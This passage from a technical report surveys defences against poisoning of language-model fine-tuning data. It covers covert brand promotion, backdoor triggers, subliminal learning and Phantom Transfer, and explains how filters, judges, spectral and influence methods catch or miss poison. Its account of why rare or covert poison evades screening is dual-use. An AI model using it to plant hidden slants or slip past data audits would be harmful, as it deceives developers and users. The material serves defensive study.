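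These tests used far more poison than the Gibble experiment, which poisoned 0.25% of its examples. At the embedding filter's rates for turkeys, precision is 96% when a quarter of the data is poisoned, but only 15% when 0.25% is. The 15% assumes that the filter would still find 68% of the poison. But in a collection of 10,000 examples, it would compare each one with its 300th nearest neighbour, and a cluster of 25 poisoned examples is too small to contain 300 neighbours.

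### When the clean data changes

A threshold that works on one clean collection can fail on another. Draganov and colleagues used Alpaca as the reference corpus, set the thresholds on Dolly, and ran the filters on a clean collection of harmful requests, the kind developers use to teach models to refuse.

| Intended false-positive rate | Word frequency | Embedding neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 3.4% |
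| 5% | 11.2% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 77.6% | 13.6% |

At the 10% setting, the word filter would have discarded more than three-quarters of a data set that contained no poison. Alpaca and Dolly both consist of everyday instructions, so comparing them doesn't show how often words such as "steal" appear in a data set about crime. The jump between 5% and 10% probably came from one or more common words crossing the threshold, because the filter discards every example that contains a flagged word. The embedding filter was steadier, but the harmful requests formed their own cluster, as the turkey prompts did. Both filters can show that a collection is unusual, but specialised collections are meant to be unusual, which is another reason to use an earlier version of the same collection as the reference.

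### Perplexity and tests for offensive language

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a response with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ to an instruction $p$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens were as hard for the model to predict, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely options. A perplexity filter removes the responses with the highest perplexity, on the theory that tampering makes text less natural.

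Chaudhari and colleagues found the opposite with the Gibble advertisements. The poisoned responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the honest ones, so the filter would have tended to discard honest responses first. The gap may be larger than a defender would normally see, because the researchers measured perplexity with Gemma2-27B, the same model that wrote the poisoned responses, and a model tends to assign high probability to its own writing. Even so, a perplexity filter has little to detect in a fluent sentence that recommends a shop. Flagging unusually low perplexity instead would mostly catch honest text written by language models, which makes up much of today's fine-tuning data.

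The likelihood-ratio detector for fake profiles avoids part of this problem because it compares two explanations for a profile, a real user and an attacker. Perplexity uses only a model of ordinary text, so it can show that a response is unusual, but it can't treat an ordinary sentence as evidence of advertising.

Chaudhari and colleagues also tried three tools for detecting prejudice and abuse. A toxicity classifier flagged no responses, poisoned or clean. A test for hurtful language gave the two groups nearly identical scores (0.008 and 0.006), and the polarity tool described earlier rated the poisoned summaries as more balanced than the clean ones. These failures were predictable because an advertisement for a shop doesn't insult anyone. A developer therefore cannot reuse an abuse filter to find advertising, but these results don't show how well a classifier trained on advertisements would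 work.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language model is the most flexible of these filters because it can read an example and assess it. Chaudhari and colleagues asked Qwen2-32B to rate responses from 1 to 10 for bias of any kind. It gave the Gibble summaries low scores, and the researchers could not distinguish the distribution of these scores from those for honest examples from five other tasks, such as news summaries and stories.

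This was a demanding test because a smaller Qwen2 model had already helped the researchers make the poison look neutral. But comparing scores across different tasks doesn't show whether the judge rates a Gibble summary as more biased than an honest summary of the same review, which a defender would want to know.

Draganov and colleagues' judge, GPT-5-mini, first read up to 1,000 examples together and listed any suspicious themes, then checked each example against the list. Target-item analysis in recommenders also looks for something that many suspect accounts share before judging them individually. This approach suits promotion, because a recommendation of a shop stands out only when it is repeated. But the first stage is more likely to miss a theme the rarer or more ordinary it is. If 25 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only two or three of them.

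Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets. Of the conversations that received the highest concern rating, 5 of 7 were poison when poison made up 12.5% of the data, 3 of 5 at 6.25%, and 1 of 3 at 3.125%. These results measure only precision, and the samples are small. The poison also encouraged extreme acts in support of a politician, which a judge should notice more easily than mild praise.

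Chaudhari and colleagues expect that a judge told about the specific bias could find the poisoned examples, but a defender rarely has that information. They instead propose a separate judge for each task, which would apply the task-specific rules described earlier, with a person to check whatever it flags. For programming tasks, the rules could include a list of approved software libraries. They suggest this approach for future work, so its error rates are unknown.

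### Distillation amplifies the poison and exposes it

Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. In Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment, the student advertised Gibble in 76.9% of its review summaries, up from the teacher's 69.4%. Some other biases increased more, such as the one towards meat dishes in recipe-review summaries, which rose from 46.8% to 72.4%.

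The researchers also spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks. On tasks that neither model had seen in training, the teacher mentioned Gibble in 5.6% of its answers and the student in 33.4%. With a different pair of models, the rate rose from 1.6% to 46.8%.

Distillation also gives the defender a second chance to find the poison, because the teacher's answers become the student's training data. The student learned from 5,000 examples, 500 of them from the poisoned task. If the teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4% of those 500, about 347 examples would contain the name. That is 6.9% of the student's data, compared with 0.25% of the teacher's. Under the earlier assumptions about length and reference corpus, Gibble's word-frequency ratio would rise from 0.5 to about 14. Developers who use distillation should therefore screen the teacher's answers even if they have already screened its training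 data. Counting names would be less useful against the meat dishes, which the teacher could describe in many different words.

### Spectral signatures

The filters so far examine text. Others examine what happens inside a neural network when it processes an example, and researchers developed most of these to find trigger backdoors. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, worked with image classifiers. In their attack, images of planes with one altered pixel carried the label "bird", so the trained network called any image with that pixel a bird. Since the pixel predicts the label so well, training tends to amplify its signal inside the network. The defence looks for this signal:

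1. Train the network on the suspect data. For every example $x_i$ with a given label, record the activations $R(x_i)$, which are the numbers that a late layer of the network produces.
2. Subtract the average $\bar R$ of these activations, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M$.
3. Find the top right singular vector $v$ of $M$, the direction in which the examples vary most.
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \left((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\right)^2$.
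5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and train a new network on the rest.

To see why this can work, let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the examples with that label, and $\Delta$ the difference between the average activations of the poisoned and clean examples. If the two groups have covariance matrices $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_D$, the covariance of the mixture is

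$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The last term adds variance only along the line between the two averages. If it is large enough, $v$ points mostly along that line, and the poisoned examples lie far out on it. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

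where neither group's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Separation here means that some threshold exists which fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples exceed and which all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones exceed. With 5% poison, the condition requires the averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart, and with 0.25% about 49. The method can succeed with smaller gaps, since Tran and colleagues made no effort to find the best constant, but the formula shows how rarity protects the poison.

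In the original experiments, altering 250 of the 5,000 images for a label was enough to make the network misclassify more than 90% of altered test images. After filtering and retraining, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's. The filter failed on raw pixels, so it depends on the network having learned to amplify the trigger. It also depends on poisoned images producing different activations from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on poisoned images whose activations lay close to those of clean images. The filter flagged 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones, and in most of the tests it caught none of the poisoned images.

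VarSelect, the recommender detector, also uses principal components, but it removes the users with the smallest loadings because real users create the leading pattern in rating data. Spectral signatures remove the examples with the largest projections, since the poison creates the leading pattern in a backdoored network. A defender who applies either rule to the wrong kind of data will mostly remove clean cases.

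Spectral signatures could easily miss poison in fine-tuning data. Suppose 5% of the examples are poisoned, their average lies 12 units from the clean average, and both groups have a variance of 1 along the line between the averages. The combined variance along that line is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 144, or about 7.8. If the clean examples have a variance of 9 in some other direction, perhaps because some responses are poems and others are code, $v$ will point in that direction instead, and the poisoned examples may have ordinary scores. Adding one sentence about a shop to a response probably changes its activations less than replacing a poem with code would.

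Grouping the examples reduces such variation. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models that process code and, like the original, handles each label separately. Free-text responses have no labels, so a developer would have to group them by task. Grouping by task would not help in a data set like the one Sun and colleagues used, where every poem was poisoned, leaving no clean poems for comparison.

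### Clustering and gradient filters

Activation clustering groups examples by the activity they produce inside the model and looks for a group that stands apart. SPECTRE adds robust statistics to spectral signatures to reduce the poison's effect on the estimate of clean data. According to *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), methods that compare examples need enough data to form reliable clusters, and can fail when poison is very rare or makes up the majority. Trigger-based detectors, including activation clustering, also performed poorly on poison without triggers, detecting less than 4% of the slanted summarisation attacks studied in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026).

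Gradient filters use the gradient of each example's loss, which shows how training on that example would adjust each of the model's parameters. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) introduces GraCeFul, which converts each gradient into frequencies, much as audio software does with sound, and keeps the low ones. It then divides the examples into two clusters and removes the smaller one. Like the recommender detectors that discard the smallest cluster of users, it will remove some examples even from a clean data set.

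GradSentry scores each example separately. It arranges the gradient of the model's output layer as a matrix, finds the 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$, and calculates

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

$H$ is near 0 if the change is concentrated in one direction and near 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example spreads the change over more directions because the model has to learn both the normal task and the trigger from it.

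The experiments used Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on four question-answering data sets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. For all four types of trigger, GradSentry found every poisoned example, and the trained model never produced the attacker's output. On one of the data sets, WebQA, the reported F1 scores imply that only 53–58% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. GraCeFul flagged almost no clean examples there but missed 10–11% of the poisoned ones. ONION, which uses perplexity to find and delete out-of-place words, did badly even against the kind of trigger it was designed to catch. When the trigger was a biblical writing style instead of a particular word, the attack succeeded against ONION more than 92% of the time on every data set.

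GradSentry's perfect true-positive rate may be partly due to the length of the answers. The gradient of the output layer is a sum with one term for each token of the response, so it cannot have more non-zero singular values than the response has tokens. A three-token answer therefore has an $H$ of at most 0.40, while a 15-token answer can reach 0.98. Most questions in these data sets have short answers, and every attack lengthened them by adding the same invitation to click a link. The filter could have been detecting length, as LengthVar probably did with simulated fake profiles. Ordinary fine-tuning responses are often hundreds of tokens long, with or without an advertisement, so $H$ might be high for nearly all of them.

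### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

An influence function estimates how giving slightly more weight to a training example $z$ would change the model's loss on a test example $t$:

$$I(z, t) = -\nabla L(t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The two gradients describe how each example would change the model. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the current parameters. Calculating $H^{-1}$ exactly is impractical for a large model, so all the methods below approximate it or omit it.

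Thota and Nilizadeh used influence to filter poisoned summarisation data. Their attacks had no triggers. The poisoned summaries reversed the document's sentiment, added abuse, changed a fact or portrayed a social group unfairly. The defender first fine-tunes a model on the suspect data and calculates each example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents. The defender then runs the 20% of examples with the largest influence through checks, one for each type of attack. For instance, the sentiment check flags a negative summary of a positive document.

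With 10% of the data poisoned, the most influential fifth contained between 71% and 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the attack. The paper reports a final precision of 86–96% and a recall (true-positive rate) of 84–94%. The recall figures cannot refer to all the poison, because the checks never see the poisoned examples that the first stage leaves out. If they refer to the poison within the top fifth, the whole filter found about 60–80% of all the poison. When the researchers spread the poison evenly across examples of high, medium and low influence, the reported recall fell from 90% to 74%.

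These results are closer to promotion than the backdoor results, but none of the attacks promoted an entity. Influence alone raised the poisoned share from 10% of the data to at most 43% of the candidates, and the rest of the increase came from the tailored checks. To find the Gibble summaries, a developer would need another check, such as the rule against recommending other products. The method also ranks examples by the size of their influence and ignores its direction. The influence limiter for recommenders, by contrast, checks whether a rating made the prediction better or worse, so it rewards an honest rater whose ratings have a large effect. This filter would treat an equally useful example as suspicious.

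An ordinary influence function can also pick out examples that merely share words with the test answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the test answer with a concept, which they represent as a direction $v$ in the model's activations. If $a(x)$ is the activation for an input $x$, the score becomes

$$I_v(z) = \nabla\big(v \cdot a(x)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

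One test used four data sets in which half the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code, arithmetic mistakes or objectionable opinions. Training on such material can make a model behave badly in general. Removing the examples most closely tied to an "evil" direction reduced this bad behaviour more than filtering with ordinary influence functions did.

A shortcut skips the gradients and scores each example by $v \cdot a(z)$, which cut the time for 1,000 examples from 1,170 seconds to 57. It sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mistakes, which don't look evil, but it did best on real data from OpenAssistant. A model trained on the 5% of examples it ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, and scored 0.8 out of 100 for evil, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on everything.

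The defender has to name the concept in advance. One direction for "evil" can cover many kinds of bad behaviour, but each promoted brand would need its own direction unless a single direction for unrequested advertising could cover them all. Kowal and colleagues did not test promotion.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) start from examples of the unwanted behaviour instead. They collected harmful answers from two models that had been fine-tuned on insecure code, then measured how closely the gradient of each training example matched the gradients of those answers. The test set had 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other, compared with 50% by chance.

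Even the better result would leave a defender with many false alarms. If the scores in both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 22% of the bad examples. If 0.25% of the examples were poisoned, only about one in twenty flagged examples would be poisoned.

Computing time is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Reddy and colleagues processed the whole Tulu 3 mixture in about an hour on eight graphics processors. Removing the 20% of examples that most resembled unsafe answers made the trained models up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack on their safety training. A developer could search the training data in the same way for examples that resemble a model's advertisements for Gibble, but only after noticing that the model was advertising it.

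## Can screening work when no single example looks promotional?

The filters described so far look for text that names the promoted entity, argues for it or differs visibly from ordinary text. A language model can also learn a preference from text that does none of these things. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the standard subliminal learning experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved wolves, using a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's request. The teacher then continued lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and separators, and trained a student, another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. Although the student never saw the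 system prompt, in one setting it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal, up from 8.9% before training.

The effect also occurs in data other than numbers. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) found it in all ten tasks they tried, including lists of colours, mathematical reasoning and news summaries. Its strength is erratic, though. News summaries almost always passed on a liking for whales but never passed on a liking for giraffes.

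### Four explanations

The first explanation is that the teacher and the student start from the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on anything such a teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified calculation by Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, shows why. If the teacher differs from the starting model by a small change $\Delta_T$, the average first step is proportional to $F\Delta_T$. The Fisher matrix $F$ measures how strongly each possible change affects the model's predictions on the training text. Since

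$$\Delta_T^{\top} F \Delta_T \ge 0$$

for any text, the step never points away from the teacher. In line with this, the effect almost vanished when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. But the theorem concerns the direction of the step, not its size. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when training adjusted all the parameters, and that it usually faded when the student had a different system prompt in testing than in training.

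Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that making one more probable also makes the other more probable. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) gives their examples, which pair 087 with owls and 747 with eagles. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), a preference for a digit leaked through a model's output vocabulary only where the researchers had left the entanglement in place. However, Schrodi and colleagues still found subliminal learning after removing entangled tokens from the data. They traced it to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different preferences would produce different tokens. The associations are also easy to mismeasure. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) reports an apparent reversal in Qwen models, which split numbers into several tokens, but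 the reversal vanished once the comparison used numbers of equal width.

Aden-Ali and colleagues offer a third account, log-linearity. A hidden instruction slightly changes the log-probability of every possible answer, including answers to unrelated requests, and these changes roughly add up over a data set. Training on a collection whose answers mostly lean the same way can therefore have the effect of the instruction, even if no writer saw it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested this on 25,000 preference pairs selected from an existing collection of 740,000. Training on them increased flattery or misaligned behaviour in five models, four of them unrelated to the model used for the selection, so the effect does not always require a shared starting point.

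*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence of a mechanism. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that the teacher's instruction acts largely like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the data, the data lost nearly all of its effect. Undoing the corresponding change in the student removed more than half of the learned preference. Across 16 animals, the student generally learned to favour the ones that a vector could make the model favour (correlation 0.75). The vector's side effects on unrelated text differ between models, which would explain why the preference rarely passes from one model to another.

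### Filters against Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (February 2026, since revised) tested filters against covert promotion in everyday instruction data. The poisoned answers were short, ordinary and never mentioned the promoted entity. Unlike most subliminal learning, the poisoning's effect passed between unrelated models. Steering vectors mostly failed to reproduce this effect, so its mechanism remains uncertain.

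The researchers ran two versions each of a word-frequency filter and a language model judge. The basic versions had no information about the attack. For the informed versions, the researchers gave the filter a clean version of the same data as a reference and told the judge the entity and the method. The table shows the share of poisoned examples each version flagged.

| Filter | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | Catholicism | United Kingdom |
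|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter, basic | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Word filter, informed | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| Judge, basic | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Judge, informed | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

On clean data, the basic word filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the basic judge 7.8%. A filter that flags poisoned and clean examples at the same rate is no better than random removal, and the basic judge did worse than random removal. This is partly because the researchers had already discarded examples that a similar judge linked to the entity.

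The same filters worked on other attacks, so they did not fail on Phantom Transfer because they were badly built. Both basic versions found every example in a backdoor data set that used the trigger "BadMagick". Both informed versions found every example in a set designed to give a model Hitler's persona. On a set about Israeli dishes, the informed judge found every example, but the word filter found none. A judge with the codebook removed all 1,035 answers that carried a hidden code and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

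The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the promoted entity as its favourite after training on the filtered data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Reagan | Stalin | Catholicism | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% at random | 78% | 59% | 66% | 36% |
| Word filter, basic | 84% | 59% | 72% | 36% |
| Word filter, informed | 84% | 57% | 68% | 34% |
| Judge, basic | 62% | 47% | 74% | 34% |
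| Judge, informed | 68% | 55% | 46% | 32% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 49% | 56% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 65% | 72% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 57% | 56% | 36% |
| Isolation forest (flags outliers) | 68% | 76% | 50% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 0% | 34% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 24% | 22% | 32% | 52% |

Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so gaps of less than about 20 points could be due to chance. Paraphrasing more than halved the rate for three of the entities but did not help with the UK. The classifier had the unrealistic advantage of training on poisoned examples for the same four entities. It chose the correct class out of five only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the poison left a faint statistical trace.

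The researchers tested the spectral and clustering methods under less than ideal conditions. They applied them to embeddings from a general-purpose sentence model, whereas spectral signatures were designed for a network already trained on the poisoned data.

### What this means for small injections

Every example in the main data sets was poisoned, so whatever a filter removed, the remaining data were still 100% poison. The second table is therefore weak evidence of how well these filters would clean a mixed collection. The flag rates are better evidence because they can be compared with the rates on clean data. One variant, in which the liking appears only after a trigger phrase, did mix poisoned and clean examples in equal numbers. That attack still worked against both the informed judge and paraphrasing.

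A typical shilling attack adds fake profiles equal to a few per cent of the real ones, and the Gibble advertisements made up 0.25% of their data set. None of the Phantom Transfer results described here involves so little poison. The share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number in tests on sets that were 40% poisoned. If that finding holds generally, an attacker would need 40,000 examples in a collection of 100,000 to get the same effect. The attack was also unpredictable. With data from the same teacher, the success rate for Reagan was 6% in one student model, 74% in another and 96% in a third.

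Research on ordinary subliminal learning also suggests that small injections would be weak. Chen and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were enough to recover the teacher's steering vector almost exactly if the student had the teacher's full probabilities for each token. A normal training set contains only the tokens sampled from the teacher, and sampling adds random noise. This noise falls with the square root of the amount of data, so 250 examples would have ten times as much noise as 25,000. Repeating the same examples doesn't help. With 500 number sequences, the student's estimate was best after 100 updates and then got worse.

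Phantom Transfer therefore shows that content filters can fail completely against a large covert attack, but not that a few dozen such examples would work. The risk is greatest when one source supplies much of the data. About 30% of the prompts in Tulu 3 belong to sets generated by a language model. If a model with a hidden slant also wrote the answers to those prompts, its share of the data would approach the shares tested. The concern extends beyond promotion, since *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

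### Attribution as a filter

Influence functions can in principle find poison whose content looks innocent. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested three methods on three models, with three animals each, in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (September 2026). The first, GradCos, measures how closely an example's gradient matches the gradient of answers naming the animal. The second is a version of GradCos that subtracts the average score for 16 other animals. The third, EK-FAC, approximates the full influence function, including the inverse Hessian.

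For each method, they trained one student on the highest-ranked tenth of the data and another on the lowest-ranked tenth, then calculated

$$Q = \frac{r_{\text{top}} - r_{\text{bottom}}}{r_{\text{full}} - r_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $r$ is how often a model names the animal, "full" is a student trained on the whole data set, and "base" is the untrained model. A $Q$ of 0 means the ranking is uninformative, and a $Q$ of 1 means the gap in $r$ between the two tenths is as large as the gap between the full and base models.

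EK-FAC worked best when it ranked individual tokens, with a $Q$ between 0.25 and 1.30 in every setting. When it ranked whole examples, its result was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine settings. The two simpler methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. One favourable case was a preference for dogs in a Qwen model. Training on the top 30% of examples produced the full effect, and students trained only on low-ranked examples named dogs less often than the untrained model did. The same method worked much less well for elephants, and the researchers found no consistent explanation.

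Selecting divergence tokens usually worked better than EK-FAC at the token level, but it requires comparison teachers that prefer other animals. Attribution has a similar problem, because the defender must already know which animal to ask about. The test was also easier than real screening in one respect, and it was less informative because all the data came from a teacher with the preference. The rankings therefore separated stronger poison from weaker poison, not poison from clean examples.

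### When poisoned and clean data nearly coincide

Covert poison presents the same problem as fake profiles that imitate the statistics of real users. A simple bound shows what a detector faces as poisoned and clean examples become more alike. Let $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ be the probabilities that a clean and a poisoned example have the features $x$ that the detector examines. Their total variation distance is

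$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

and every detector that uses only those features satisfies

$$t - f \le d$$

where $t$ is its true-positive rate and $f$ its false-positive rate. If $d$ is 0.02 and the detector may flag 1% of clean examples, it can find at most 3% of the poison. With 0.25% of the data poisoned, its precision would be at most 0.7%. A cleverer classifier cannot escape the bound without using other features.

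Poisoned examples must differ from clean ones in some way, because otherwise training on them would have the same effect as training on clean data. Subliminal data resemble clean data in words and topics, but a particular model assigns them different probabilities. Fake profiles are harder to disguise than covert text because they must include a rating of the target item, while covert text need not mention the promoted entity.

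Small differences also add up. Suppose a phrase occurs in 10% of clean answers and 12% of poisoned ones, which makes $d$ 0.02 for that feature. Among 10,000 poisoned answers from one contributor, it would occur about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, an obvious excess given that the usual random variation is about 30. Among 25 answers, it would occur about 3 times instead of 2.5, a difference too small to detect. If the 10,000 answers were mixed into a million with no record of who supplied them, the excess of 200 would be smaller than the random variation of about 300. Recording who supplied each example can therefore reveal an attack that can't be detected from the text alone, provided the attacker supplied enough examples from one account.

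### Other information that could separate them

Access to the model that wrote the data is especially useful. Hu and colleagues showed that, in theory, the system prompt that makes the data most probable is the one the teacher had. Their method, SALVE, first finds a list of numbers that makes the data most probable when used in place of a system prompt. It then has the same model put the numbers into words, and keeps the wordings under which the data are most probable. In 18 of 20 runs on data made of number sequences, the resulting prompt named the teacher's favourite animal. Seven other methods of searching for a prompt never did. SALVE worked even on data from which the student had learned nothing.

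This resembles the likelihood-ratio test for fake profiles. The average loss per token was 0.410 with the teacher's real prompt and 0.516 with the default one. A typical 30-token answer was therefore about 24 times as probable under the real prompt, even though it looked like random numbers. If 0.25% of the data were poisoned, a ratio of 24 would raise the chance that an example was poisoned to about 6%. That is too low to classify a single example as poisoned, but the ratio provides far more evidence than reading the text does. SALVE's main tests used data built to contain the effect, so its performance when only a small share of the data is poisoned is unknown.

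It also helps to know that several data sets came from the same model. Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, trains a copy of the base model on each set and records the change in its parameters. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how the changes vary between sets, the method calculates

$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

STIFLE picks out a change that all the sets share, much as target-item analysis does with suspect accounts. When the researchers exaggerated this change, the model mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, so a defender would not need to guess the preference in advance. They tested only one model. STIFLE also returns a direction for clean data, so someone has to check what the direction does.

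In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a whole data set what preference a model would learn from it. They averaged the activations that the examples produced in the model before it was trained on them, added this average to its activations during questioning, and counted how often the model named the favoured entity. Keyword and judge filters found nothing in these data. The method predicted that a preference for pandas would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and training raised it to 30.0%. For Reagan it predicted 22.0%, but the actual figure was 98.4%. For New York it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the preference fell to 3.4%. The researchers also chose the strength of the added average that gave the best result, which a defender could not do without knowing the answer. All the examples in these sets carried the bias, and they expect mixed data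 to be harder.

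## Can training limit the harm of poisoned examples that were not found?

Robust training limits how much undetected poisoned examples can change a language model, much as robust aggregation limits the effect of undetected fake profiles on a recommender. A recommender combines ratings, so its designers can use a median instead of a mean, but fine-tuning combines several things, and each needs its own robust method.

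| What the developer combines | Robust method | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Trimmed mean, median, Krum | Contributors whose updates stay separate |
| Models | Voting, agreement between sources | Several models, each trained on part of the data |
| Preference judgements | Median across raters, outlier terms | Usually a record of each rater's judgements |
| Contributors' shares | Caps, earned influence | Accounts that are hard to multiply |

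### Combining gradients

Robust gradient aggregation comes from federated learning, in which clients such as hospitals keep their data and send a central server only the change their data would make to the model. The server normally averages these updates, so one extreme update can change the model a lot. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reviews alternatives to averaging. Two of them, the trimmed mean and the median, work as they do for ratings but are applied to each model parameter separately.

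Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. As *KeTS* (2025) explains, if at most $c$ of $n$ clients are malicious, Krum gives each update $g_i$ the score

$$K_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|g_i - g_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-c-2$ updates closest to $g_i$. The server applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the others.

Suppose the five contributors in the earlier brand example train separately, and a single parameter controls how favourably the model writes about Duet. Each contributor's update to that parameter equals their average stance: −0.1 for Farah, −0.7 for Hana, +0.1 for Ivo, +2.0 for Jo, and 0 for Goran, who wrote nothing about Duet. The mean is +0.26. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean if the server drops one value at each end. With $c = 1$, Krum also selects Goran's update of 0.

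The same rules can stop a model from learning from a lone expert. If only Goran supplied answers in Icelandic, the updates to a parameter for Icelandic might be 1 for Goran and 0 for everyone else. The median and the trimmed mean would be 0. With Krum, the model would learn Icelandic only when Krum selected Goran's update, and Krum tends to select updates that are similar to the rest.

These rules suit separate contributors because all of Jo's poison stays in Jo's update. Ordinary fine-tuning shuffles all the examples together. If 1% of them are poisoned and eight processors each average the gradients of 1,000 examples, every average includes about ten poisoned examples and no average stands out. Comparing the gradients of single examples does not work much better, because a poem and a translation have very different gradients even when neither is poisoned.

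*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) proves that the best of these rules give optimal protection against data poisoning for a certain class of loss functions. The proof covers only untargeted attacks, which make a model worse in general, so it does not apply to promotion, a targeted attack that changes only a few answers.

### Voting among models trained on separate parts

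Partition voting keeps poisoned examples apart by training many models. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed it for image classifiers:

1. Use a hash function, which turns each example into a number, to assign the example to one of $k$ parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding one example never moves another.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
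3. For a new input, return the answer that most models choose.

PORE, the recommender defence, votes in a similar way but draws random samples that can overlap. With separate parts, adding or removing one example affects only one model and so at most one vote. Suppose 50 models split 34 to 16. In the worst case, a poisoned example turns this into 33 to 17, which reduces the gap by two. Nine poisoned examples produce a 25–25 tie. In general, the vote tolerates

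$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - b}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. The value of $b$ is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 if it loses them, so the 34–16 vote tolerates eight or nine added examples. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

Splitting the data to get this guarantee lowers accuracy, because each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. With 50 parts, the vote was right 70.2% of the time, and for half of the test images it was both right and guaranteed to withstand nine changes. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 55.7%, and for half of the test images the vote was both right and guaranteed to withstand only five changes. The number of models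 also limits the guarantee, since a vote among $k$ models can tolerate at most $k/2$ changes.

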